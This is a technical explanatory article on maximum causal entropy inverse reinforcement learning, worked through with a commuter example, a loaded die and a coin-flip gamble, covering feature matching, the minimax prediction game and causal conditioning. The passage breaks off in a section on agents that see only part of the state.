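# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning

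## Background: predicting an agent from its observed decisions

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a method for predicting the decisions of an agent that acts with some purpose, such as a driver on the way to work. Its inputs are the averages of a few measured quantities in the agent's past behaviour and a model of how the agent's surroundings respond to each action. It produces a probability for every action the agent might take next, and a set of weights that one can read, with some caution, as the agent's preferences. Brian Ziebart developed the method with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University around 2010. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart applied it to the routes of taxi drivers, the movements of pedestrians indoors and play in multi-player games.

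Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which gives a numerical score for each situation and action, to search for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. This is appealing partly because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other factors. Both could drive, but neither was confident of being able to specify how much weight each factor should get.

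Economists studied much the same problem separately. In his 1987 work on dynamic discrete choice, John Rust inferred preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields arrived at closely related formulas. The largest published application they know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

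### The decision process

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state and action, and a horizon (the number of time steps before the process ends). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) uses the example of ships heading for a port. The state is a ship's position on a grid, the actions are the four compass directions, and a ship that steers north may move one square, move two or stay where it is. Many definitions add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they arrive.

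A smaller example is easier to work through by hand. Each morning, a commuter chooses between two roads. The main road always makes the commuter late. The back road is clear half the time, and the commuter then arrives on time without having to make another decision. The other half of the time it is jammed, and the commuter can either wait and be late or take a detour and be on time.

| State | Action | What follows |
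|---|---|---|
| Home | Main road | Late |
| Home | Back road | Clear road with probability ½, jam with probability ½ |
| Clear road | (no choice) | On time |
| Jam | Wait | Late |
| Jam | Detour | On time |

The jam is the one random event, and the driver finds out about it only after choosing the back road. There is no discounting, and the driver makes at most two decisions.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state and, where needed, at each time step. The commuter's policy has two parameters, the probability *b* of taking the back road and the probability *d* of taking a detour once in a jam. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, such as home, back road, jam, detour, on time. Its probability is the product of its action probabilities under the policy and its state transition probabilities under the dynamics, here *b* × ½ × *d*.

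A feature is a measured quantity that accumulates along a trajectory. For a taxi it might be miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The commuter has a single feature, equal to 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The feature expectation of a policy is the average total of the feature over the policy's trajectories, which for the commuter is simply the probability of being on time:

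*b* × (½ + ½*d*)

A driver who makes both choices by flipping a fair coin has *b* = *d* = ½ and is on time with probability 0.375. The real driver does better, with an observed on-time average of 0.679 over many mornings. An observer who wants to predict this driver knows the layout in the table and this average, but not how often the driver took either road or waited out a jam.

### Scoring a prediction

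Log-loss measures how bad a probabilistic prediction was, as minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives the back road a probability of 0.8 loses −ln 0.8 = 0.223 if the driver takes it and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 if the driver takes the main road. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural and the bit when it has base 2; one bit is 0.693 nats. The loss for a sequence of decisions is the sum of the losses for each decision, because the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities given to each decision in turn. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

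The entropy of a distribution P, E[−log P(Y)], is the expected log-loss of a predictor who knows P exactly. It measures the uncertainty that remains even when the probabilities are known. A choice between two roads has an entropy of 0.693 nats if the roads are equally likely, and 0.500 nats if their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra expected loss from predicting with the wrong distribution. If the true probabilities are *p* and the predicted ones are *q*, it equals the sum over outcomes of *p* log(*p*/*q*). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the driver takes the back road with probability 0.8 and the forecaster predicts 0.5, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.500 is the entropy of the driver's choice and 0.193 is the relative entropy.

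### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In its simplest form, the inverse problem is to find a reward that makes observed behaviour optimal in a Markov decision process whose reward is unknown. Russell (1998) posed it for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, though control engineers had been studying a closely related problem, inverse optimal control, since the 1960s. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also identified the main obstacle, that any given policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, which they called degeneracy.

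The simplest reward that fits the observed policy is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so all policies are optimal and the reward can't be used to predict which one the agent will follow. Ng and Russell's heuristic remedy was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that puts the observed policy as far ahead of the alternatives as possible.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish differences between rewards that never change the optimal policy, such as doubling every reward, from differences that do change it, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. For example, observing a commuter only on a clear main road would give no evidence of what the commuter would do in a traffic jam.

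For the commuter whose on-time average is 0.679, the problem is worse than having too many candidate rewards. Suppose the reward depends only on arriving on time, which is worth θ. If θ is positive, the optimal policy is to take the back road every day and detour around every jam, which always gets the commuter in on time. If θ is negative, the optimal policy is to be late every day. Neither policy gives an average of 0.679. The commuter's behaviour is optimal only if θ = 0, but then every policy is optimal, so the reward can't be used to predict what the commuter will do.

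This is the usual situation with real demonstrations, because people are inconsistent and models of their surroundings leave things out. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, note that usually no truly optimal policy reproduces the observed feature averages, while many policies with some randomness do. The commuter's average gives one equation in two unknowns, *b*(1 + *d*) = 1.358, which a curve of policies satisfies. A driver who always takes the back road and detours around 35.8% of jams is on time with probability 0.679. The probability is the same for a driver who takes the back road on 80% of mornings and detours around 69.75% of jams, and for one who takes it on 67.9% of mornings and detours around every jam. Forecasts for these drivers would be quite different, since the first never uses the main road and the last uses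 it on almost a third of mornings.

### What matching the features guarantees

Given so much slack, it may seem odd to build a method on feature expectations at all. The justification is an argument of Abbeel and Ng, and it is short. Assume that the agent's reward is linear in the features, so that each state's reward is a weighted sum θ·f of its feature values f, with weights θ that the observer does not know. The expected total reward of a policy π is then

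E[Σ θ·f] = θ·E[Σ f] = θ·μ(π),

where μ(π) is the vector of feature expectations. The weights come outside the expectation because they are constants. Everything about the policy that matters for its total reward is therefore in μ(π), and two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same total whatever θ may be. If being on time is worth ten pounds to the commuter, all three of the policies above earn £6.79 a morning on average; if it is worth two, all three earn £1.36. The observer can match the driver's performance without ever learning which figure is right.

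Approximate matching gives approximate equality. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1. If the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, then

|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, and the second uses the scaling of the weights. Conversely, if two policies have different feature expectations, weights that point along the difference make one policy earn more than the other, so an imitator who does not know θ can be sure of equal performance only by matching the feature expectations.

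In practice μ_E is itself an estimate from a limited number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm comes within ε of the demonstrator's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features. The requirement grows only a little faster than the number of features, but it quadruples when the tolerance halves.

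The guarantee depends on the observer recording every feature the agent cares about. Suppose the commuter also dislikes detours because they burn petrol, but the observer has not recorded them. The policy that always takes the back road involves a detour on 18% of mornings, and the policy that detours around every jam involves one on 34%. Their on-time averages are identical, but this driver would prefer the first. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward departs slightly from a linear function of the features, the imitator's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest departure. This bound is reassuring only when the missing feature is minor.

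### From imitation to prediction

Abbeel and Ng wanted equal performance, since their aim was a machine that drives as well as its teacher. They say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. It starts with an arbitrary policy, finds weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far, and computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats the last two steps until the demonstrator has no appreciable lead. It can then match μ_E by mixing the policies it has collected, which means drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory and following it to the end.

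Such a mixture can forecast the demonstrator very poorly. In the commuter example, if the algorithm starts with the policy that always takes the main road, it finds one further policy, which takes the back road and detours around every jam, and mixes the two with probabilities 0.321 and 0.679. The mixture has exactly the right average, but it gives probability zero to waiting in a jam, so a forecaster who relied on it would incur an infinite log-loss if the driver waited on even one morning. If the algorithm starts with the coin-flipping policy instead, it mixes about 51% coin-flipping with 49% perfect punctuality, and the driver waits in a jam on about 6% of mornings. The difference comes entirely from the starting policy, and nothing in the data favours either mixture.

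In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that many policies and many mixtures of policies match the features, and that earlier work offered no rule for choosing among them. They used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most uncertain distribution that agrees with the known averages. They applied it to whole paths through Pittsburgh's road network, which they modelled as deterministic, so that a driver who turns into a street always ends up in it. For environments with randomness, they offered an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. That assumption looks doubtful for the commuter's jam, since the driver has a decision to make only if the jam occurs.

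Two years later, Ziebart and colleagues removed the need for the approximation by replacing the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has already seen. Ziebart's thesis, from the same year, covers the method at greater length, with extensions to games and more algorithms. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), published in an information-theory journal, presents the idea more generally, as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses maximum causal entropy to choose among feature-matching policies in mean-field games, which model very large populations where each member responds to the population's overall behaviour.

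## Maximum entropy as the best prediction against the worst case

Every policy along a curve matches the commuter's on-time average, and the principle of maximum entropy selects one of them. The argument for this choice is easiest to follow for a single random outcome, and a similar argument later covers sequences of decisions. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave the principle its modern form in 1957. He treated statistical mechanics as reasoning from incomplete information and recommended the maximum entropy distribution as the least biased choice.

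Jaynes's best-known illustration is a loaded die, which Penfield (2003) traces to a 1962 summer school at Brandeis University. In the version taught at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, someone rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps only the average number of spots, which is 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The problem is to give a probability for each face on the next roll.

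Many dice have this average. One might land on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half. Another might land only on 3 and 6, equally often, and a third might show 1 on 30% of rolls and 6 on the rest. Game theory gives a more concrete account of what a forecaster gains by using the distribution called "least biased", which the label alone doesn't explain.

### The prediction game

The game has two players, a predictor and "nature", the customary name for whatever fixes the true probabilities. The predictor chooses a distribution q over the outcomes, and nature chooses the true distribution P. The predictor's loss is the expected log-loss, E_P[−log q(X)]. The game is zero-sum, meaning that nature gains what the predictor loses.

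Nature may choose any distribution P with E_P[f(X)] = μ, where f(x) gives the feature values of outcome x and μ gives their known averages. For the die, f(x) is the number of spots and μ is 4.5. The predictor may name any distribution q, including one with the wrong average. A cautious predictor judges each q by its largest loss over the P that nature may choose, and looks for the q whose largest loss is smallest, called the minimax prediction.

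### Why the maximum entropy distribution wins

To find the distribution with the highest entropy, attach a multiplier to each constraint and set the derivative with respect to each probability p(x) to zero:

−log p(x) − 1 + θ·f(x) + ν = 0.

Here θ contains one multiplier for each feature, and ν is the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for p(x) gives

p\*(x) = exp(θ·f(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(x)),

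with the sum running over all outcomes. The remaining step is to adjust θ until the averages come out at μ. With finitely many outcomes this works whenever μ lies strictly inside the range of possible averages. It fails at the edges: a die that averages exactly 6 must always land on 6, and no finite θ produces that.

The calculus only identifies a candidate. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, give a short proof that the candidate both maximises entropy and is the minimax prediction. Take minus the logarithm of p\*:

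−log p\*(x) = log Z(θ) − θ·f(x).

The log-loss is linear in the features, so its expectation depends on P only through the average features, which are μ for every P that nature may choose:

E_P[−log p\*(X)] = log Z(θ) − θ·μ.

P no longer appears on the right-hand side, so a predictor who chooses p\* has the same expected loss whichever permitted distribution nature chooses. A prediction with this property is called an equaliser. One permitted distribution is P\*, which has probabilities p\* and the right averages. The expected loss under P\* is its entropy, H(P\*), so the expected loss is H(P\*) under every permitted distribution.

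No prediction can have an expected loss below H(P) when P is the true distribution. Hence H(P) ≤ E_P[−log p\*(X)] = H(P\*) for every permitted P, which confirms that P\* has the highest entropy. Now suppose the predictor names some other distribution q. Nature can reply with P\*, and the predictor pays

E_P\*[−log q(X)] = H(P\*) + D(P\*‖q),

where D is the relative entropy, which is positive unless q equals p\*. Every other prediction therefore has a worst case above H(P\*), while the worst case of p\* is exactly H(P\*). This completes the proof.

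The result is the same whoever moves first. If nature had to reveal P in advance, the predictor would copy it and have an expected loss of H(P), so nature would choose the distribution with the most entropy and the loss would again be H(P\*). The predictor also doesn't have to be forced to respect the known averages, because, as Grünwald and Dawid stress, the best prediction respects them anyway.

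### The loaded die

For the die, the exponential form means that each face is r times as probable as the face one spot lower, where r = e^θ. The average is 4.5 when the sum of (x − 4.5)r^x over the six faces is zero. Dividing by r and doubling turns this into

3r⁵ + r⁴ − r³ − 3r² − 5r − 7 = 0.

The only positive root is about 1.449, so θ is about 0.371, in agreement with a numerical solution from the Predictive Science Lab. The probabilities and their log-losses in nats are:

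| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Log-loss | 2.912 | 2.541 | 2.170 | 1.799 | 1.428 | 1.057 |

The log-loss falls by 0.371 with each extra spot, so the expected loss is 3.283 − 0.371 × 4.5, or about 1.614 nats, for any die that averages 4.5. The next table compares this prediction with three others. The "hedged" forecaster gives 4 and 5 a probability of 0.45 each and the other four faces 0.025 each.

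| True die (all average 4.5) | Maximum entropy | Uniform | Half on 4, half on 5 | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5, equally often | 1.614 | 1.792 | 0.693 | 0.799 |
| 3 or 6, equally often | 1.614 | 1.792 | infinite | 3.689 |
| 1 on 30% of rolls, 6 on 70% | 1.614 | 1.792 | infinite | 3.689 |
| The maximum entropy die | 1.614 | 1.792 | infinite | 2.518 |

Putting all the probability on 4 and 5 works very well if the die lands only on those faces, but the loss is infinite if it can land on any other. Giving the other faces a little probability makes the loss finite, but the worst-case loss is still more than twice that of the maximum entropy prediction.

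The uniform prediction is also an equaliser, since its log-loss is ln 6 for every face. Every prediction of the exponential form is an equaliser too, because its log-loss is linear in the number of spots, so its expected log-loss depends only on the average. With θ = 0.6, for example, the expected log-loss is 1.668 nats for every distribution with the known average. The maximum entropy prediction has the lowest expected log-loss of these equalisers, 0.178 nats a roll less than the uniform prediction. This difference is how much knowing the average reduces the expected log-loss that a forecaster can guarantee in the worst case.

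### From averages to other constraints and losses

The game goes back at least to Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*. In Topsøe's version, an observer chooses a code for recording what a physical system does, while nature chooses a distribution consistent with how someone prepared the system. The observer's loss is the average code word length, which is equivalent to log-loss. Topsøe called an equaliser a "cost-stable" strategy.

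Topsøe's theorem holds for any convex set of distributions whose entropies have a finite upper bound, not only for sets defined by constraints on averages. A set is convex if mixing two of its members always gives another member, as it does when the members all have the same average. For any such set, the observer's best code is unique and its worst-case expected length is the maximum entropy, although the code need not be an equaliser.

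This result requires the set of allowed distributions to be convex. Suppose nature can choose only among six-sided dice that each always land on one particular face. Every such die has zero entropy, so the maximum entropy is zero, but a predictor who doesn't know which face will come up can't guarantee a log loss below ln 6.

Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) named this the Code Length Game and argued that its equilibrium is a more basic principle than maximum entropy, because a player looking for nature's best strategy is led to maximise entropy without assuming that principle separately. They also give the observer's side of the game equal attention, which helps when there are infinitely many outcomes, because a best code can exist even when no permitted distribution attains the maximum entropy.

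Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses. They define the generalised entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows that distribution. For log-loss this is ordinary entropy. Under fairly broad conditions, the distribution with the highest generalised entropy again leads to a minimax decision, but the decision depends on the loss.

In one of their examples, the possible outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, and the average is known. If the average is 0.75, the maximum entropy prediction gives the outcomes probabilities of about 0.038, 0.174 and 0.788. Under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities, the minimax prediction is 0, 0.25 and 0.75. It gives −1 no probability, even though −1 can occur. If it does, the Brier penalty is at most 2, but the penalty under log-loss would be infinite.

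The equaliser property can disappear too. With that Brier forecast, the expected loss is 0.375 if the forecast matches the true distribution, but 0.3125 if the true distribution gives −1 probability 1/8 and 1 probability 7/8. The forecast still has the smallest worst-case expected loss, but its expected loss now depends on the true distribution.

Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, maximising entropy is not enough to find the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss. For a coin about which nothing is known, the distribution with the highest generalised entropy is 50–50. Every guessing strategy is wrong half the time against a 50–50 coin, including always guessing heads. But only guessing heads and tails at random with equal probability keeps the chance of error at one half for every possible coin.

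The argument for ordinary entropy is therefore only as strong as the argument for log-loss. Log-loss is a natural choice for a forecaster who wants probabilities for everything an agent might do, but a less obvious one for a forecaster who only needs to predict the most likely action.

### Nature is not an adversary

Harremoës and Topsøe accept that no real opponent chose the die's distribution to make the forecaster do badly. They use the fictional opponent to represent the forecaster's own ignorance. If the forecaster knows only the averages, there is no basis for assuming that the true distribution is more favorable than the worst case. A forecaster who thinks a permitted distribution is absurd evidently knows something more, and should add it to the constraints.

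This is a fair defence of the set-up, but it relies heavily on the constraints. Real knowledge is often only "probably not", which a list of exact averages cannot express. A Bayesian would put a prior probability on each possible die and update it with the evidence, and the result would usually differ from the maximum entropy distribution. Grünwald and Dawid say they intend neither to advocate nor criticise the principle. They warn that minimax methods have their own problems, and that the conflict with Bayesian updating also applies to their generalised version of maximum entropy.

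The equaliser property weakens this objection. The forecaster's expected loss is 1.614 nats whether the die's distribution is chosen to hurt the forecaster, to help, or with no aim at all, so the guarantee does not assume an adversary. However, the forecaster gives up the chance of a lower loss when the die is more predictable than in the worst case. If the die lands only on 4 and 5, someone who knows this has an expected loss of 0.693 nats, which is 0.920 nats less than the maximum entropy forecaster's.

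The theorem therefore bounds the loss but gives no reason to think the die resembles the prediction. The CWI slides call the maximum entropy distribution "a first rather wild guess" and note that the half-and-half die could be the real one.

A separate argument connects maximum entropy with what is likely, but it assumes that the samples come from a uniform distribution. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains it in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). If we draw many large samples from that distribution and keep only those with a given average, nearly all of them will have frequencies close to the maximum entropy distribution. For example, if a fair die averaged 4.5 over 10,000 rolls by an extraordinary fluke, about 35% of the rolls would be sixes. But the die would still be fair, so the right probability for a six on the next roll would still be one in six.

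### Which averages to impose

The theorem does not determine which averages a forecaster should use. Suppose a die lands only on 3 and 6, equally often, and three observers each record one fact about it. The first records the average number of spots, 4.5, and predicts the distribution in the table, with an expected loss of 1.614 nats. The second records that half the rolls are sixes and predicts 0.5 for a six and 0.1 for every other face, with an expected loss of 1.498 nats. The third records that half the rolls are even, which is also true of a fair die, and so predicts the uniform distribution, with an expected loss of 1.792 nats. Each observer has made the best prediction against the worst case, given what they recorded, and each has exactly the expected loss given by the theorem.

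Maximum entropy also requires choosing how to turn data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expectation of each feature equal to its observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that other ways of constructing constraints from the same data lead to very different probabilities. Shalizi calls the usual rule "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory". Some models of random networks, for example, concentrate probability around two very different kinds of network. A feature's expected value then lies between its values for the two kinds, so a model fitted to an observed value in that range makes that value extremely improbable.

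For the die, the usual rule does little harm because the average of 10,000 rolls will rarely be wrong by more than 0.05. Since the log-loss changes by 0.371 for each spot, an error of 0.05 raises the forecaster's expected loss by less than 0.02 nats. With ten rolls, the error in the average could easily be ten times as large or more.

Shalizi also objects more broadly that a statistician normally has the individual observations and needn't reduce them to a few averages. Anyone who had kept all 10,000 rolls could impose the frequency of every face as a constraint, and the maximum entropy distribution would then equal those frequencies. Someone who keeps only the average chooses to ignore everything else about the rolls. That choice is easier to defend for an agent's behaviour, where the possible trajectories may far outnumber the recorded ones, so most have an observed frequency of zero.

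## Causal entropy: conditioning only on what the agent has already seen

A die gives a single result, but an agent's decisions alternate with chance events, such as the commuter's traffic jam. The observer already knows the probabilities of these events and wants to predict only the decisions. Before maximising entropy, the observer must therefore choose which uncertainty to count and what information to take as given at each decision.

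### Predicting an action from its consequences

Statisticians usually condition on variables that they don't need to predict. For example, a conditional random field, a common model for labelling the words of a sentence, defines the probability of the labels given all the words, including those after the word being labelled. This is reasonable because the whole sentence is available before the labelling starts.

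For an agent, the same approach would use P(A|S), the probability of the actions given the states. Write A_t and S_t for the action and state at step t, S_1:t for the states up to step t, and T for the last decision. By the chain rule,

P(A|S) = ∏ P(A_t | S_1:T, A_1:t−1).

A conditional model conditions each action on every state, including those that come after it. The commuter can meet a jam only on the back road, so the probability of the back road given a jam later that morning is 1, whatever the commuter's policy. This probability is correct for recorded trips, but it doesn't help predict which road the commuter will take on leaving home. Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2010 that conditional models assume all the side information is available in advance, whereas an agent in a random environment learns each state only after taking the actions that lead to it.

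### Causal conditioning

The remedy is to stop the conditioning at the present step:

P(A||S) = ∏ P(A_t | S_1:t, A_1:t−1).

This is the causally conditioned probability of the actions, written with a double bar to distinguish it from ordinary conditional probability. If the policy depends only on the current state, each factor is the policy's probability for that action. For the morning when the driver takes the back road, meets a jam and then takes the detour, the product is *b* × *d*, which leaves out the jam's probability of ½.

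Gerhard Kramer introduced the notation in a 1998 thesis on communication channels with feedback, building on James Massey's 1990 paper on directed information. Massey's problem resembles the commuter's. Suppose a line is so noisy that each received bit is a fair coin flip, whatever the sender transmits. The sender sees each received bit and transmits it next. The sent and received sequences are then identical apart from a shift of one step. Their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is close to one bit per step, even though no message can get through.

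Directed information avoids this by respecting the order of events. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, give Massey's definition as

I(X→Y) = Σ I(X_1:t ; Y_t | Y_1:t−1).

Each term measures how much the inputs so far reveal about the current output, beyond what earlier outputs reveal. For the useless line, every term is zero. Permuter and colleagues also interpret directed information through gambling. If a gambler receives a tip before each of a series of horse races, the best bets follow the causally conditioned distribution of the winners. The tips then raise the expected logarithm of the gambler's final wealth by the directed information from tips to winners.

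Causal conditioning also separates the agent from its environment. Writing out a trajectory in the order in which it happens, state, action, state, action, gives

P(A,S) = P(A||S) × P(S||A), where P(S||A) = ∏ P(S_t | S_1:t−1, A_1:t−1).

The first factor is the policy and the second is the dynamics, so the observer can vary one while holding the other fixed. The ordinary factorisation, P(A|S) × P(S), mixes the two. For example, the probability that the commuter meets a jam is *b*/2, which depends on the driver as well as the traffic. In *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Chen and Ziebart (2013) applied the principle to estimating a system's unknown dynamics.

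### Causal entropy and conditional entropy

Causal entropy is the expected log-loss of a policy that predicts its own actions as the states appear:

H(A||S) = E[−log P(A||S)] = Σ H(A_t | S_1:t, A_1:t−1).

The commuter's causal entropy is the entropy of the choice at home plus *b*/2 times the entropy of the choice in a jam, where *b*/2 is the probability of reaching that second choice. The driver who takes the back road on 80% of mornings and detours around 69.75% of jams has a causal entropy of 0.500 + 0.4 × 0.613 = 0.746 nats.

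Conditional entropy, H(A|S), can never be larger, because each of its terms conditions on the same information plus the later states, and extra information cannot increase entropy on average. The two factorisations of P(A,S) give the exact difference:

H(A||S) − H(A|S) = H(S) − H(S||A).

The right-hand side is the directed information from past actions to states, or how much past actions help to predict the next state. It is zero if the actions don't influence the states, as when the action is whether to carry an umbrella and the states are the weather. For the driver above it is 0.500 nats, the whole entropy of the choice at home. The next state always reveals which road the driver took, so the conditional entropy includes only the 0.245 nats from the choice in a jam. If the record also includes whether the driver arrived on time, it reveals that choice too, so the conditional entropy is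 zero for every policy.

### The entropy of whole trajectories

Another candidate is the entropy of the complete trajectory, states and actions together. Taking logarithms of the causal factorisation splits it into two parts:

H(S,A) = H(A||S) + H(S||A).

The second part is the entropy of the environment's transitions. The agent can't control the transition probabilities, but its policy determines which transitions it faces, so it can raise the total entropy by going where outcomes are most random. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) calls this the environment's "bonus entropy".

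Suppose a driver has two equally convenient car parks, and the observer's features do not distinguish them. In the first, the driver always gets the same bay. In the second, an attendant picks one of 1,000 bays at random. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories gives the second car park a probability of 1000/1001. If the observer stops recording bay numbers, that probability falls to one half, although the driver has not changed. Maximising causal entropy gives one half whether or not the observer records bay numbers.

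The commuter example shows the effect of all three choices. Each row below gives the policy that maximises one kind of entropy among policies with an on-time average of 0.679. The entropies count states only up to the last decision.

| Entropy maximised | Probability of back road | Probability of detour in a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.776 | 0.750 |
| Conditional | 0.983 | 0.382 |
| Whole trajectory | 0.822 | 0.651 |

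The conditional criterion doesn't count randomness in the choice made at home, so its policy takes the back road nearly every morning to reach the only choice whose randomness it does count. The whole-trajectory criterion also favours the back road, because the traffic there is random.

### A gamble on a fair coin

The errors can be much larger than this. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble with reward +4 or −4, each equally likely. The maximum causal entropy policy weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward. Both expected rewards are 0, so it takes the gamble half the time.

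In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues began with a different construction. They fixed the result of every possible action in advance, which makes the environment deterministic, weighted each trajectory by the exponential of its reward, and then averaged over the possible results. If the coin is going to win, the agent gambles with probability e⁴/(1 + e⁴) = 0.982, and if it is going to lose, with probability 0.018. The average is exactly one half, as in the causal policy, but the agent wins 98% of its gambles because its choice depends on a coin toss that hasn't happened yet.

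This average is generally intractable, and their approximation for random environments avoids it by treating the normalising constant as the same for every set of results. In the gamble the two constants are 55.6 and 1.02. The approximation weights each trajectory by its exponentiated reward times its transition probabilities. The safe action has weight 1, and the gamble has weight

½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ = cosh(4) = 27.3,

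so the agent gambles with probability cosh(4)/(1 + cosh(4)), or about 96%. Changing the stakes shows when this matters:

| Payments from the gamble | Causal policy | 2008 approximation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| +4 or −4 | 0.500 | 0.965 |
| +4 or −1000 | practically 0 | 0.965 |

The approximation does little harm when the stakes are small. It also works well for the commuter, giving probabilities of 0.777 and 0.749, almost the same as the causal policy's, because a clear road and a jam with a detour available are worth similar amounts. But when the stakes are large, the best outcome dominates the sum and the size of the loss hardly matters. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example where a shortcut leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or −100, and the approximation can still give the shortcut a higher probability than a longer route that is certain to earn the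 reward of 1.

Log transition probabilities are added to the reward in the weights' exponents. In the gamble, winning has weight exp(4 − ln 2), as if the agent could choose to win by giving up 0.693 of reward. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues called this interpretation "disconcerting", since it implies that the agent can give up reward to choose its next state. The weights put 96% of the probability on trajectories that win, but no policy can win more than half the time.

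Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the same fault to conditioning on the agent's success when inferring which actions it probably took. A gambler's success, for example, is evidence about the gambler's luck as well as their actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about exact inference, which shifts the transition probabilities towards favourable outcomes.

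Levine's correction is to hold the dynamics at their true values and look for the policy whose trajectories come closest, in relative entropy, to the weighted distribution. If R is the total reward and Z the normalising constant, the relative entropy is

E[log(P(A||S) P(S||A))] − E[log(P(S||A) e^R / Z)] = log Z − E[R] − H(A||S).

The dynamics cancel, so the closest policy maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. In the gamble, that policy again chooses each option with equal probability.

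Ziebart's group had made much the same correction before the 2010 paper. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues called their 2008 treatment approximate and instead maximised entropy relative to the trajectory probabilities given by the dynamics alone. With the dynamics held fixed, this subtracts exactly the transition entropy and leaves the causal entropy. Their printed formula lacks a logarithm that the 2010 version has. The 2010 paper added the connection to Massey and Kramer, and with it a prediction guarantee that the earlier approach lacks.

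The causal policy accepts and declines the gamble with equal probability, but this isn't evidence that people are indifferent to risk. A cautious person might decline the gamble four times out of five. No weight on the payment could reproduce that, because both actions have the same expected payment. The observer would need another feature, such as one that equals 1 whenever the agent loses money.

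### Deterministic dynamics

If every action has only one possible result, the transition entropy is zero and the entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy. The transition probabilities in the 2008 weights are all 1, so the formula can't overvalue an action for its lucky outcomes. Gleave and Toyer prove that, from a fixed starting state, the maximum causal entropy policy then gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is the 2008 formula. If the gamble always gave a reward of 4, both methods would choose it with probability 0.982. The fault therefore doesn't affect the 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, which modelled the road network as deterministic.

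Conditional entropy is unsuitable even here. If each turn at a junction leads to a different street, the sequence of streets reveals every turn the driver made on the way, so almost no uncertainty is left.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Often an agent doesn't see the full state. Ziebart and colleagues use the example of a mechanic with a car that won't start. The mechanic can test a component, which reveals whether it works, or repair it, but never sees the condition of all the parts at once. The causally conditioned probability then uses the observations O in place of the states:

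P(A||O) = ∏ P(A_t | O_1:t, A_1:t−1).

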